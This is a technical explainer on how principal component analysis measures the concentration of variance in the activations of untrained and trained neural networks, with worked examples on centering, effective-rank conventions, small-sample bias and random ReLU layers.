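# Why a few principal components explain much of the variance in the activations of untrained neural networks

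## What does it mean for a few principal components to explain most of the variance?

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method for finding the directions along which a set of data points varies most. Researchers who apply it to the internal activity of neural networks often find that a few directions, such as ten out of several hundred, account for a large share of the variance. Much the same happens in untrained networks, whose weights still have their initial random values, so the pattern does not require learning. This report is about the untrained case. The measurement needs some care, because choices that seem minor can change the share of variance explained from a few percent to half or more.

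### Layers, activation vectors and random weights

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers. In the simplest kind, each layer consists of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function (the activation function) to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The number of units in a layer is its width, written *d*, and the number of layers is the network's depth. For any one input, the *d* outputs of a layer form a list called the activation vector, which is a point in *d*-dimensional space. A thousand inputs give a cloud of a thousand points, and PCA describes the shape of that cloud.

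What counts as one point depends on the architecture. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, computes an activation vector at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word), so a single document supplies hundreds of points. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every place in an image. *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations* (Janik and Witaszczyk, 2020) treats each place as a separate point, so each vector has one entry per filter.

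Researchers usually draw each initial weight independently from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean zero, but the spread of that distribution varies between studies. By default, *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) sets the variance of each weight to one divided by the number of inputs its unit receives, which keeps the typical size of the unit's weighted sum the same at any width. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) uses the initialization of the language model GPT-2, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for most weight matrices and a smaller one for the feed-forward layers.

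Here, an untrained network is one whose weights all still have their random initial values. Zhong and Andreas's "random transformers" do not quite qualify, because they freeze the random inner layers but train the input embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output embedding, which turns the final vectors into predictions. Training the input embedding changes the vectors that enter the random layers, so it can change how much of the activations' variance a few principal components explain.

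### From covariance to explained variance

Feucht (2026), in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, gives the recipe for activations in plain terms. Collect *n* activation vectors and subtract their average from each. Multiply each resulting column vector by its own transpose, which gives a table of *d* × *d* numbers, and average the *n* tables. The result is the covariance matrix,

$$C = \mathbb{E}\left[(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^{\top}\right],$$

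where $x$ is an activation vector and $\mu$ is the average one. Each diagonal entry of $C$ is the variance of one unit. Each off-diagonal entry measures how far two units rise and fall together. The diagonal entries add up to the total variance, which is also the mean squared distance of the points from the center of the cloud.

An eigenvector of $C$ is a direction $v$ that the matrix only stretches, so that $Cv = \lambda v$, where the stretching factor $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. Because $C$ is symmetric, it has *d* eigenvectors at right angles to one another. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the cloud along its eigenvector. These eigenvectors are the principal components (PCs). *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) describes PCA as creating new uncorrelated variables that successively maximize variance. PC1 is the direction of greatest variance, PC2 is the direction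 of greatest variance at right angles to PC1, and so on.

Switching from the original axes to the PCs only rotates the cloud, so the eigenvalues also add up to the total variance. The explained variance of the first *k* components is their share of it:

$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}.$$

The fraction of variance explained by the top *k* principal components is the fraction of the squared spread that remains if we keep only the average vector and each point's position along those *k* directions. A high fraction does not imply that the network uses those directions.

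If the covariance matrix of a four-unit layer has eigenvalues 6, 2, 1 and 1, the total variance is 10, so PC1 explains 60%, the first two PCs explain 80%, and the first three explain 90%. One can also fix the share of variance and count how many components are needed to reach it. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) does this with thresholds such as 98%.

### What subtracting the mean changes

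Suppose the analyst forgets to subtract the average, or decides not to. The matrix is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[xx^{\top}\right] = C + \mu\mu^{\top}.$$

The eigenvalues of the uncentered matrix add up to the mean squared length of the activation vectors, which this text calls energy, rather than to the variance. The extra term $\mu\mu^{\top}$ contributes only along the direction of the average vector $\mu$. When $\mu$ is large compared with the spread of the activations, the top eigenvector points almost exactly along $\mu$, and its share of the energy mostly measures how far the activations are from the origin.

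Suppose a layer has 512 units that vary independently, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. After centering, every direction explains 1/512 of the variance. Without centering, the differences between inputs are the same, but the total energy is 1,024, half from the variance and half from the mean, and the mean direction alone accounts for 513 of it, or 50.1%.

Real layers can show the same effect, because ReLU outputs are never negative and so have positive averages. The uncentered version is right for some purposes. Everett analyzes the raw vectors because one aim is to study how the mean grows across layers. But readers can mistake an uncentered figure for a centered one, because people sometimes use "covariance" for both. Feucht points out that ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a language model, relies on what amounts to an uncentered covariance matrix. *Transformers learn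 factored representations* writes the covariance matrix as $A^{\top}A$, where $A$ holds the activations. This formula gives a covariance (up to a constant factor) only if every column of $A$ averages to zero.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to center activations, which generally give different dimensionalities. One subtracts each unit's average over the inputs, and the other subtracts each input's average over the units. "Centering" usually means the first, as it does here.

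A direction can still dominate for an uninteresting reason after centering. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that PC1 explains 70–99.9% of the variance in centered activations from the middle layers of trained language models. The cause is massive activations, which are enormous values in a few units at a few token positions. So few positions barely change the mean over all tokens, so subtracting the mean leaves the outliers in place. Dropping the first token position from the sample reduces PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but leaves it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. A reader therefore needs to know which vectors were analyzed as well as whether they were centered.

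### Counting the directions in use

Reporting explained variance requires choosing *k* or a threshold, and Janik and Witaszczyk object that this is an arbitrary extra parameter. Several measures avoid it by summarizing all the eigenvalues (the spectrum) in one number. These measures all equal *k* when *k* eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, but they can differ on any other spectrum, sometimes by a lot.

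The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. For eigenvalues of 6, 2, 1 and 1, it is 100/42, or about 2.38. Chun and colleagues describe it as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. Adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the rank of a matrix by one but barely changes the participation ratio. They also cite an earlier finding that if the participation ratio is *m*, the *m* largest eigenvalues typically explain 70–80% of the variance. This fits the example, where the two largest explain 80%.

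The effective rank is the exponential of the Shannon entropy $-\sum p_i \ln p_i$, where each $p_i$ is a value in the spectrum divided by the total. Researchers disagree about which values to use. Janik and Witaszczyk, who call the measure effective dimension, use the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which here give proportions of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 and an effective rank of 2.97. Everett uses singular values. For a matrix of centered activations, these are the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, apart from a constant that cancels, and the effective rank becomes 3.71. Square roots narrow the gap between large and small values, so the singular-value version is never lower. Everett also usually divides by the width, so a value of 0.5 at width 256 corresponds to 128 directions.

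The stable rank is the total energy divided by the energy along the strongest direction. For centered data, this equals 1 divided by PC1's share of the variance. Here it is 10/6, or about 1.67.

These differences seem minor with four eigenvalues, but more serious in the made-up layer above, whose uncentered spectrum has one eigenvalue of 513 and 511 eigenvalues of 1.

| Measure | Eigenvalues 6, 2, 1, 1 | One eigenvalue of 513, and 511 of 1 |
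|---|---|---|
| Share of the top direction | 60% | 50.1% |
| Stable rank | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| Participation ratio | 2.38 | 3.98 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 2.97 | 45 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 3.71 | 467 |

Two researchers could correctly report effective dimensions of 2 and 467 for the same activations. The stable rank depends only on the largest eigenvalue and the total, and the participation ratio gives small eigenvalues very little weight, but a long flat tail of small eigenvalues can still add substantially to the effective rank. Comparing figures across studies therefore requires checking the measure, the convention and the centering used in each.

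### The isotropic yardstick, and what small samples do to it

The natural baseline for judging a share of the variance is an isotropic cloud, which has equal variance in every direction, so any *k* of *d* directions explain exactly *k/d* of it. Ten directions therefore explain 7.8% of the variance at width 128, 2.0% at width 512 and 1.0% at width 1,024. Zhong and Andreas use networks of all three widths, so their percentages need to be compared with different baselines. A top-ten share of 30% is about fifteen times the baseline at width 512 but less than four times the baseline at width 128.

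But this yardstick assumes that we know the true covariance matrix. In practice we have only *n* vectors, and PCA finds the directions in which those particular vectors vary most. Some of that variation is due to chance, so the largest eigenvalues come out too large even when the true cloud is round.

The Marchenko-Pastur law, which *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) dates to 1967, says by how much. Take *n* independent vectors whose *d* coordinates are independent with variance 1, and let both numbers be large. Every true eigenvalue is 1, but the sample eigenvalues spread out. In the notation of *Projection Pursuit with Applications to scRNA Sequencing Data* (2019), the upper edge of their range is

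$$\left(1 + \sqrt{d/n}\right)^2.$$

With as many vectors as dimensions, the edge is at 4, so the top PC appears to have about four times the average variance even though its true variance is the same as every other direction's. The edge falls slowly toward 1 as vectors are added, reaching 1.73 with ten vectors per dimension and 1.21 with a hundred. *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions* (2016) concludes that the top sample eigenvalue overestimates the true one unless *d/n* is close to zero. *On the overestimation of the largest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix* (2017) proves that the overestimation also occurs beyond round clouds, for more general spectra in which the largest eigenvalue does not stand apart from the others.

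A small sample can make variance look more concentrated than it is. For 512 vectors of width 512, the Marchenko-Pastur distribution predicts that the top ten PCs will appear to explain about 7% of the variance, when the true share is 2.0%. With only eleven vectors, ten PCs always explain 100%, because eleven centered points span at most ten dimensions. For chance alone to produce a share of 30% at width 512, the sample would have to be only around fifty vectors. An experiment with many thousands of independent vectors is therefore fairly safe from this objection. Tokens from the same document resemble one another, however, so they count as fewer independent vectors than their number suggests.

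A small sample can also hide a direction that has more variance than the others. Suppose the others all have variance 1. According to *High dimensional PCA* (2020), if that direction's variance is no more than $1 + \sqrt{d/n}$, the largest sample eigenvalue has the same limiting distribution as it would if that direction also had variance 1. When *n* = *d*, the direction needs more than twice the variance of the others to be detectable from the largest sample eigenvalue. The sample eigenvectors also need not converge to the true ones, which *PCA in High Dimensions* (2018) lists among the main problems when the dimension is comparable to the sample size.

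The one-number measures inherit the bias. Chun and colleagues consider an experimenter who presents *P* inputs and records *Q* units, both drawn at random from much larger populations, and they find that

$$\frac{1}{\text{measured ratio}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\text{true ratio}},$$

when the vectors have roughly equal lengths and all the quantities are large. For an artificial network the analyst can usually record every unit in the layer, so the middle term drops out. An isotropic layer of width 512 then has a true participation ratio of 512 and, on 512 inputs, a measured one of about 256. The Marchenko-Pastur law leads to the same number by a separate route. Chun and colleagues trace the bias to terms in which the same input or unit appears twice, and their corrected estimator leaves those terms out.

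Noise has the opposite effect. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), each point is an average of one token's vectors over several contexts. The leftover error in those averages is roughly equal in all directions, which makes the cloud look rounder than it is and raises the participation ratio. The variance behind this error differed by a factor of seven hundred between the models compared, so the bias would not have cancelled out. *Through the Looking Glass* corrects for it by splitting the contexts into two halves and computing the ratio from the covariance between the two sets of averages. An untrained network that always gives the same output for the same input has no such error, unless the analyst averages first.

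### The neuron basis

Besides the PCs, a layer has a fixed set of directions called the neuron basis, which consists of its coordinate axes, one for each unit. The top-*k* neuron share is the variance of the *k* most variable units divided by the total variance. Zhong and Andreas calculate it alongside the PC share, with *k* = 10 for both, to find out whether the variation is confined to a few directions, to a few units, or to neither.

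The top *k* PCs always explain at least as much of the total variance as the top *k* neurons, because PCA finds the best set of *k* perpendicular directions and the neuron axes are one candidate set. The size of the gap is therefore the informative part. Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.9. Each neuron holds 50% of the variance, but the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 1.9 and 0.1, so PC1 explains 95%. Since the two neurons vary equally, all the concentration comes from their correlation.

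Sampling error, however, inflates the share of the top PCs more than the share of the most variable units. For 512 isotropic Gaussian vectors of width 512, the ten most variable units hold about 2.3% of the sample variance, barely above the true 2.0%, while the top ten PCs hold the 7% calculated earlier. With this few samples, the top PCs appear to hold three times as much variance as the top units, even though the distribution is isotropic.

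## How concentrated are random networks, and how do trained ones compare?

Zhong and Andreas give the most detailed figures, comparing transformers with frozen random inner layers to transformers trained in full. In the last layer of a language model 512 units wide, the top ten PCs explained 31.7% of the variance with random inner layers and 17.6% after full training. They would explain 2.0% if the variance were equal in every direction. On several other tasks, however, the fully trained model's variance was more concentrated. The "random" models also had trained embeddings, so part of their concentration may be learned.

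### Random inner layers with trained embeddings

Zhong and Andreas studied which abilities a transformer has before training. They trained models like GPT-2, which predict each token from the tokens before it, in two ways. Full training adjusted every weight, while embedding-only training adjusted just the two embeddings. The second method froze the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

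With embedding-only training, two-layer models of width 1,024 reached 100% accuracy on four algorithmic tasks: adding two numbers modulo 199, finding the value that goes with a marker in a list of up to 30 pairs (needle-in-a-haystack), adding two ten-digit numbers, and deciding whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced. Embedding-only training did much worse when the model had to store a lot of arbitrary information. In a memorization task with 262,144 random associations, models of width 128 learned 4.5% of them with embedding-only training and 80.5% with full training. On TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a width-512 model with random inner layers predicted text only about as well as a fully trained model of width 32.

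Zhong and Andreas then fed randomly chosen inputs to these models and collected the activation vectors after the embedding and after each layer. They calculated the share of variance explained by the top ten principal components and by the top ten neurons, and took the median over several models. They do not state whether they subtracted the mean. If they did not, the figures for principal components could be inflated.

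These are the results for four-layer language models of width 512, where ten isotropic directions or ten equally variable neurons would hold 2.0%:

| Share of variance | Embedding | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 PCs, random inner layers | 43.0% | 30.2% | 31.8% | 32.1% | 31.7% |
| Top 10 PCs, full training | 29.5% | 27.3% | 24.3% | 23.2% | 17.6% |
| Top 10 neurons, random inner layers | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
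| Top 10 neurons, full training | 8.6% | 16.4% | 14.7% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

In the random layers, the top ten PCs hold about 16 times the isotropic share of the variance, while the top ten neurons hold only about 1.5 times the isotropic share. In the fully trained models, the variance is less concentrated in the top PCs but more concentrated in the top neurons. In their first layer, the top ten of 512 neurons hold 16.4% of the variance, about eight times the isotropic share.

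Results for the other tasks are less consistent. Each cell in the next table gives the values for the embedding, layer 1 and layer 2, in that order. The isotropic share is 1.0% for the four algorithmic tasks (width 1,024) and 7.8% for memorization (width 128).

| Task | Inner layers | Top 10 PCs (%) | Top 10 neurons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Random | 72.9 / 63.6 / 44.7 | 2.8 / 3.3 / 2.9 |
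| | Trained | 42.0 / 21.5 / 13.8 | 3.8 / 1.6 / 3.4 |
| Needle-in-a-haystack | Random | 31.3 / 30.0 / 21.5 | 1.8 / 1.8 / 1.6 |
| | Trained | 35.5 / 83.5 / 47.7 | 1.5 / 5.2 / 2.8 |
| Decimal addition | Random | 55.1 / 72.7 / 63.5 | 2.0 / 3.9 / 2.8 |
| | Trained | 45.3 / 87.0 / 87.3 | 1.7 / 3.3 / 2.6 |
| Balanced parentheses | Random | 74.9 / 85.8 / 80.9 | 4.9 / 4.0 / 3.7 |
| | Trained | 72.0 / 99.4 / 98.2 | 2.9 / 7.8 / 18.0 |
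| Memorization | Random | 27.5 / 27.5 / 24.7 | 9.9 / 9.8 / 9.7 |
| | Trained | 15.0 / 25.3 / 23.4 | 10.2 / 12.2 / 10.5 |

On modular addition, the top ten PCs of layer 2 explain 44.7% of the variance with random inner layers and 13.8% after full training. On needle-in-a-haystack, they explain more after full training (47.7%) than with random inner layers (21.5%). Fully trained networks are also more concentrated on decimal addition and balanced parentheses. Zhong and Andreas repeated those last three tasks at width 512, and full training again produced more concentrated hidden layers on all three.

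A possible reason is that the algorithmic tasks need few dimensions. Zhong and Andreas construct solutions by hand and show that the number of dimensions required does not grow with the width of the network, and that six are enough for modular addition. A fully trained network can therefore put most of its variance into a few directions without losing accuracy, whereas predicting text presumably requires more directions. But this does not explain modular addition, where the fully trained network spreads its variance over far more directions than it needs.

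The memorization result is weaker than Zhong and Andreas suggest. They write that random transformers are much more concentrated than fully trained ones on this task, as on language modeling, and they link this to the random models' poorer performance. In the embedding, the top principal components do explain much more of the variance in the random model (27.5%) than in the trained one (15.0%). But in the two hidden layers the gap is only 2.2 and 1.3 percentage points, even though the trained model learned 80.5% of the associations and the random one 4.5%. All the hidden-layer figures are also only about three times what they would be if the variance were equal in every direction.

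The isotropic baseline is too low for some of the other tasks. In the parentheses task, the input has only three different tokens (the two parentheses and a question mark) and at most 61 positions. Each vector after the embedding is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. Three token vectors differ along at most two dimensions and 61 position vectors along at most 60, so after centering, the sums span at most 62 of the 1,024 dimensions. Their top ten PCs must therefore explain at least 10/62 of the variance, or 16%, even if every embedding is random. The 74.9% in the table is less than five times this minimum, though it is about 75 times the isotropic baseline.

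Halving the width from 1,024 to 512 doubles the isotropic share, but in layer 2 of the random models the measured top-ten share rose only from 80.9% to 84.7% on parentheses and fell from 63.5% to 51.4% on decimal addition. Only needle-in-a-haystack showed a large increase, from 21.5% to 33.9%. If the variance were spread slightly unevenly over the whole space, the top-ten share should have roughly doubled on each task. The results on the first two tasks suggest that a limited set of directions carries most of the variance at either width.

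### How much of this is learned?

Zhong and Andreas explain the concentration as a result of training. In their account, the random inner layers already compute many different functions on different subspaces, and embedding-only training finds input vectors that steer the activations into a small subspace where the layers compute the right function. They call this "subspace selection". In another experiment consistent with this idea, they trained width-512 transformers with random inner layers to imitate smaller random transformers, and the error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32. The frozen layers could apparently reproduce a computation only if it needed few dimensions.

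Comparing successive layers also suggests that much of the concentration comes from the embedding. In the language model, the top ten PCs explain 43.0% of the variance before the vectors reach any random layer, and 30–32% afterward. On modular addition, the share falls from 72.9% to 63.6% and then to 44.7%. In needle-in-a-haystack, no random layer is more concentrated than the trained embedding, and in memorization the first layer is only as concentrated as the embedding. In decimal addition and parentheses, however, the first random layer raises the share by 11 to 18 percentage points. Random layers can therefore increase concentration, but in these experiments they more often reduce it.

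Zhong and Andreas also trained models in which only the output embedding could change. The output embedding comes after the last layer, so these models have exactly the same activations as an untrained network. Zhong and Andreas report these models' accuracy (17.7% on needle-in-a-haystack, for example) but leave them out of the variance tables. Including them would have separated the two effects.

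### Networks with no training at all

For networks that are untrained in the strict sense, *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2023) proves a result about pairs of fully connected or convolutional networks that have the same architecture but independent random weights. When both networks receive the same data, the activation vectors of one approach a rotated copy of the other's as the layers get wider. (The rotation may include a reflection, and the proof assumes that the covariance eigenvalues fall off fast enough.) Rotation does not change these eigenvalues, so the spectrum of a wide untrained network depends on the data and the architecture, and hardly at all on the particular draw of weights. The top few PCs therefore explain nearly the same share of the variance from one random seed to another.

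The theorem does not quantify how concentrated the spectrum is. Most measurements on untrained transformers concern a related property, anisotropy, which researchers usually measure as the average cosine similarity between activation vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) took a single transformer block with the random initial weights of BERT, an early language model, and gave it 16 sequences of 512 tokens drawn at random from an untrained embedding table. The output vectors had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the input vectors. The same happened when they added a common vector to every input, whatever the length of that common vector.

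This measure does not center the data, and it mostly reflects the mean. Scale every activation vector to length 1 and call the results $u_1, \dots, u_n$, with average $\bar{u}$. The average cosine over all pairs, counting each vector paired with itself, is then

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} u_i^{\top}u_j = \lVert \bar{u} \rVert^2.$$

The share of the scaled vectors' energy that lies along the mean direction is at least as large as their average cosine. Godey and colleagues found an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer of several trained speech models, so one direction holds at least 20% of the energy in each of those layers. The average cosine doesn't measure how the vectors are spread after centering. It would be the same whether they were spread equally in all directions or lay along a single line.

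Godey and colleagues ran random tokens instead of real text through one untrained transformer block and found a small increase in anisotropy. This supports a modest version of their conclusion that transformers have an inherent tendency toward anisotropy. Neither this result nor Everett's uncentered measurements show that a few PCs explain most of the centered variance.

*On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024) comes closer to a centered measurement. It runs 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens each through randomly initialized versions of BERT and measures how far the tokens in an excerpt are from all sharing the same vector. With attention layers alone, this distance shrinks exponentially with depth. Adding LayerNorm, a step that rescales each activation vector, keeps it well above zero. The distance shows whether the tokens still differ from one another,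 but not how many directions they differ along.

A direct test would be easy with the Pythia language models from EleutherAI, a research group. It released checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from throughout training, including step 0, before the first update. Running centered PCA on activations from the step-0 checkpoint and later ones, using the same text, would show how training changes the concentration of variance. The embeddings at step 0 are also untrained, so they would not complicate the comparison.

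### Does training concentrate the variance or spread it out?

The clearest picture of how the spectrum changes during training comes from these same Pythia models and from OLMo-2, another family with public checkpoints. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) ran 15,000 web texts through successive checkpoints and recorded the last layer's activation vector at each text's final token. They then computed the effective rank from the covariance eigenvalues of these vectors. Their formula assumes centered features, but they do not mention subtracting the mean.

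The effective rank dropped quickly at the very start of training, while the learning rate was still ramping up, and early checkpoints in this phase produced repetitive text that took little account of context. The rank then grew by a factor of two to three, and later declined as the variance gathered along the leading eigenvectors. Li and colleagues found this sequence in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, in intermediate layers as well as the last one. The largest OLMo-2 model they tracked showed signs of further rises and falls late in training.

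The initial drop implies that these language models are less concentrated at the start of training than shortly afterward, at least at the last token. A comparison between a random network and a trained one therefore depends on when training stops. Training could appear to concentrate variance if it stopped during the early collapse, or to spread it out if it stopped at the end of the expansion. Zhong and Andreas compare their models only at the end of training, so their figures don't show whether variance spread out steadily or became more concentrated before spreading out.

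Li and colleagues reproduce the three phases in a model simple enough to analyze. It consists of a linear map that produces the activations and a linear classifier on top, trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for next-token prediction. Common classes separate from one another first, and the leading directions of the activations and the classifier align. The activations then expand as the model becomes more confident about the common classes, which raises the effective rank. The rare classes separate last. By then there are more classes than dimensions, so the model reuses existing directions. Each direction grows in proportion to its current strength, so the strongest grows fastest and the effective rank falls.

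The final compression occurs only when some classes are much more common than others and there are fewer dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions, since a few words make up much of any text and the vocabulary is far larger than the model's width. When Li and colleagues removed either condition, the compression disappeared. When they replaced cross-entropy with squared error, the activations only expanded until they leveled off. This is good evidence about the simplified model, but it is less certain that the same mechanism drives a full transformer, because the analysis leaves out attention and nonlinear layers.

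Post-training can also make the spectrum more or less concentrated. In a Llama-based model, Li and colleagues saw the effective rank rise during fine-tuning on example answers and again during training on human preferences, then fall during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

Image classifiers change differently during training. Waleffe and Rekatsinas (2020), in *Principal Component Networks*, trained a small convolutional network called Conv4 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. After every epoch (one pass through the training data), they ran centered PCA on the 8,192 activations that enter the first fully connected layer and counted the PCs with a variance above 0.1. The count grew slowly to about 50 during the first two epochs, while test accuracy reached 70%, close to its eventual peak of 75%. Between epochs 2 and 5 the count rose to about 200. After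 that the network was overfitting, and the count kept rising rapidly. Waleffe and Rekatsinas suspect that most of the directions added after epoch 2 are noise.

The rise from 50 to 200 directions could come from variance spreading more evenly across PCs, from larger activations, or from both, because the threshold is an absolute amount of variance rather than a share of the total. If training merely doubled every activation, every variance would quadruple. A direction that had a variance of 0.03 would then pass the threshold, even though no PC's share of the total had changed. Either way, 200 directions are only 2.4% of the 8,192 available.

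The activations in a classifier's last hidden layer can end up varying in very few directions if training continues long enough after the network already classifies its training images correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this in 2020 and called it neural collapse. The activation vectors for all the images in a class converge to the class average, and the class averages move until they are all equally far apart. With *C* equally common classes, the activations converge to *C* points, which after centering span *C* − 1 dimensions with equal variance in each.

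For ten classes, this means nine PCs explain all the variance, 11.1% each. For a thousand classes, 999 PCs would explain equal shares, and the top ten would explain just 1.0%. In a layer of width 2,048, the top ten would explain 0.5% if the activations were isotropic, so a completely collapsed network would look almost isotropic by this measure. The top-ten share therefore depends as much on the number of classes as on the collapse. The Conv4 result does not contradict this, because Waleffe and Rekatsinas examined an earlier layer, mostly over a few epochs, and counted directions with little variance that neural collapse would eventually remove.

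The earlier layers of a trained classifier may not resemble its last layer. Guth and colleagues trained two kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. In most hidden layers, the eigenvalues roughly followed a power law with an index of −1, so the tenth eigenvalue was about a tenth of the first and the hundredth about a hundredth. If a layer of width 512 followed this law exactly, its top ten PCs would explain 43% of the variance and its participation ratio would be about 28. Such a spectrum is concentrated but has a long tail, with no sudden cutoff at the number of classes.

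Guth and colleagues do not subtract the mean when they define these covariances. In their scattering network, a standardization step after the nonlinearity leaves little mean to subtract. Their other architecture is a version of ResNet-18 with ReLU, so a positive mean could account for some of its largest eigenvalue. They also find that the learned weights project the incoming activations onto relatively few directions, about 30 in one layer of width 128, and that the nonlinearity then expands the result into many directions again. This helps to explain how a network can learn a low-dimensional set of features and still have a long-tailed spectrum in every layer.

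These trained networks are hard to compare because the studies sample activations differently. The very high PC1 shares that Delisle and Tan measured, for instance, come from massive activations at a few token positions. A study that records only the last token of each text, as Li and colleagues do, will probably miss most of those outliers. *Logic Before Language* (2026), which tracks language models that first trained on formal derivations, also uses the final token and specifies that the covariance is centered, so its effective ranks are at least comparable across checkpoints.

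Training settings also matter. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examines 108 OLMo models trained with many different setups. It mainly studies the effective rank of the output embedding matrix, which was more closely related to choices such as batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) than to the model's performance. Models with higher rank usually performed better, but there were many exceptions in both directions. The final-layer activations showed broadly similar trends, with less variation between models. Two fully trained networks of the same design can therefore differ in how concentrated their activations are, and a gap between one trained network and one random network may partly reflect the training settings.

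## What does one random layer do to the variance?

A single random ReLU layer concentrates energy much more than it concentrates variance. When the inputs are isotropic and Gaussian, about 32% of the energy of the activation vectors lies along one direction, regardless of width. Subtracting the mean removes almost all of the energy along that direction, and no principal component then stands out. If the inputs differ a lot in length, however, one strong direction remains even after centering.

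### Where the 32% comes from

Take inputs with $d_0$ coordinates, each an independent Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The layer has $d$ units and no bias terms, and its random weights have variance $1/d_0$. Each unit's weighted sum $z$, called its pre-activation, is very nearly a standard Gaussian variable. The unit then outputs

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \frac{z}{2} + \frac{|z|}{2}.$$

The first term averages to zero, and $|z|$ in the second has a mean of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. The mean square is 1/2, because ReLU keeps only the positive half of the distribution.

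The average activation vector therefore has $d$ entries of about 0.399 and a squared length of $d/(2\pi)$. The total energy is $d/2$. The share of the energy along the mean direction is

$$\frac{d/(2\pi)}{d/2} = \frac{1}{\pi} \approx 31.8\%,$$

and the width cancels. At width 512, this one direction has 163 times the isotropic share.

*When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (Davis and Drusvyatskiy, 2025) proves that this holds for any fixed weight matrix, not only random ones. For Gaussian inputs, the stable rank of a ReLU layer's output is very likely to be at most slightly more than π, given enough inputs. Scaling up a unit's weights increases its squared mean and its energy by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The same bound also holds with the roles reversed, for arbitrary fixed inputs and random Gaussian weights. In that case, the strong direction is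 the one along which all units have equal values.

Everett measured the stable rank after one activation function in untrained networks of width 256, averaging over three random seeds. The results were within 6% of the values calculated from the mean alone.

The 31.8% is also close to the 31.7% that Zhong and Andreas found for the top ten PCs in the last layer of their language model. This looks like a coincidence, because their figure covers ten directions instead of one and describes the output of a whole transformer layer, which contains much more than a ReLU.

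Other activation functions give different shares. These are the values for standard Gaussian pre-activations, including GELU, a smoother function that many transformers use in place of ReLU:

| Activation function | Mean | Mean square | Share of energy along the mean direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 0.798 | 1.000 | 63.7% |
| ReLU | 0.399 | 0.500 | 31.8% |
| GELU | 0.282 | 0.425 | 18.7% |
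| tanh | 0 | 0.394 | 0% |

The S-shaped function tanh produces no mean direction because its positive and negative outputs cancel. SwiGLU, which is common in recent language models, produces almost none. It multiplies two numbers computed with separate weight matrices, after passing one of them through a smooth function similar to ReLU. The other number is negative as often as positive, so the products average nearly zero. Davis and Drusvyatskiy found that the stable rank of a random SwiGLU layer grows in proportion to its width, while that of a ReLU layer stays bounded.

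The mean also matters for training. *Hyperparameter Transfer for Dense Associative Memories* (2026) considers the matrix of inner products between a layer's outputs for a batch of inputs. The mean contributes one eigenvalue roughly equal to the product of the width, the batch size and the squared mean. With 512 ReLU units and 512 inputs, this eigenvalue is about 41,700, while the others average about 174. If the width and batch size both double, the large eigenvalue quadruples but the others double, so no single rule for scaling the learning rate suits both. Davis and Drusvyatskiy argue that a low stable rank favors optimizers such as Muon, which adjust all the directions of a weight matrix by similar amounts.

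### What remains after centering

The variance of a ReLU unit's output is $1/2 - 1/(2\pi)$, or 0.341. The linear term $z/2$ contributes 0.25 of this, or 73%, and $|z|/2$ contributes the other 0.091. The two terms are uncorrelated, both within a unit and between units, because flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of $z/2$ but doesn't change $|z|/2$.

The covariance matrix of the linear terms is $\tfrac{1}{4}WW^{\top}$, where $W$ is the weight matrix. These terms only stretch and rotate the input distribution, so their variance is spread over all the input's directions, or over as many directions as the layer has units if that is fewer. When $d_0$ is large, two random weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the $|z|$ terms of different units are almost uncorrelated and add roughly the same variance in every direction.

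A random matrix stretches some directions more than others. The Marchenko-Pastur law applies here too, with the rows of $W$ taking the place of the samples. If the input and the layer both have 512 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue of $WW^{\top}$ is again about four times the average. The top ten PCs then explain about 7% of the variance in the linear part and 2% of the rest, or about 6% of the total. This is three times the isotropic share, but PC1 explains only about 0.6%. Unlike the small-sample bias, this unevenness is part of the layer's true covariance matrix, so collecting more inputs will not remove it.

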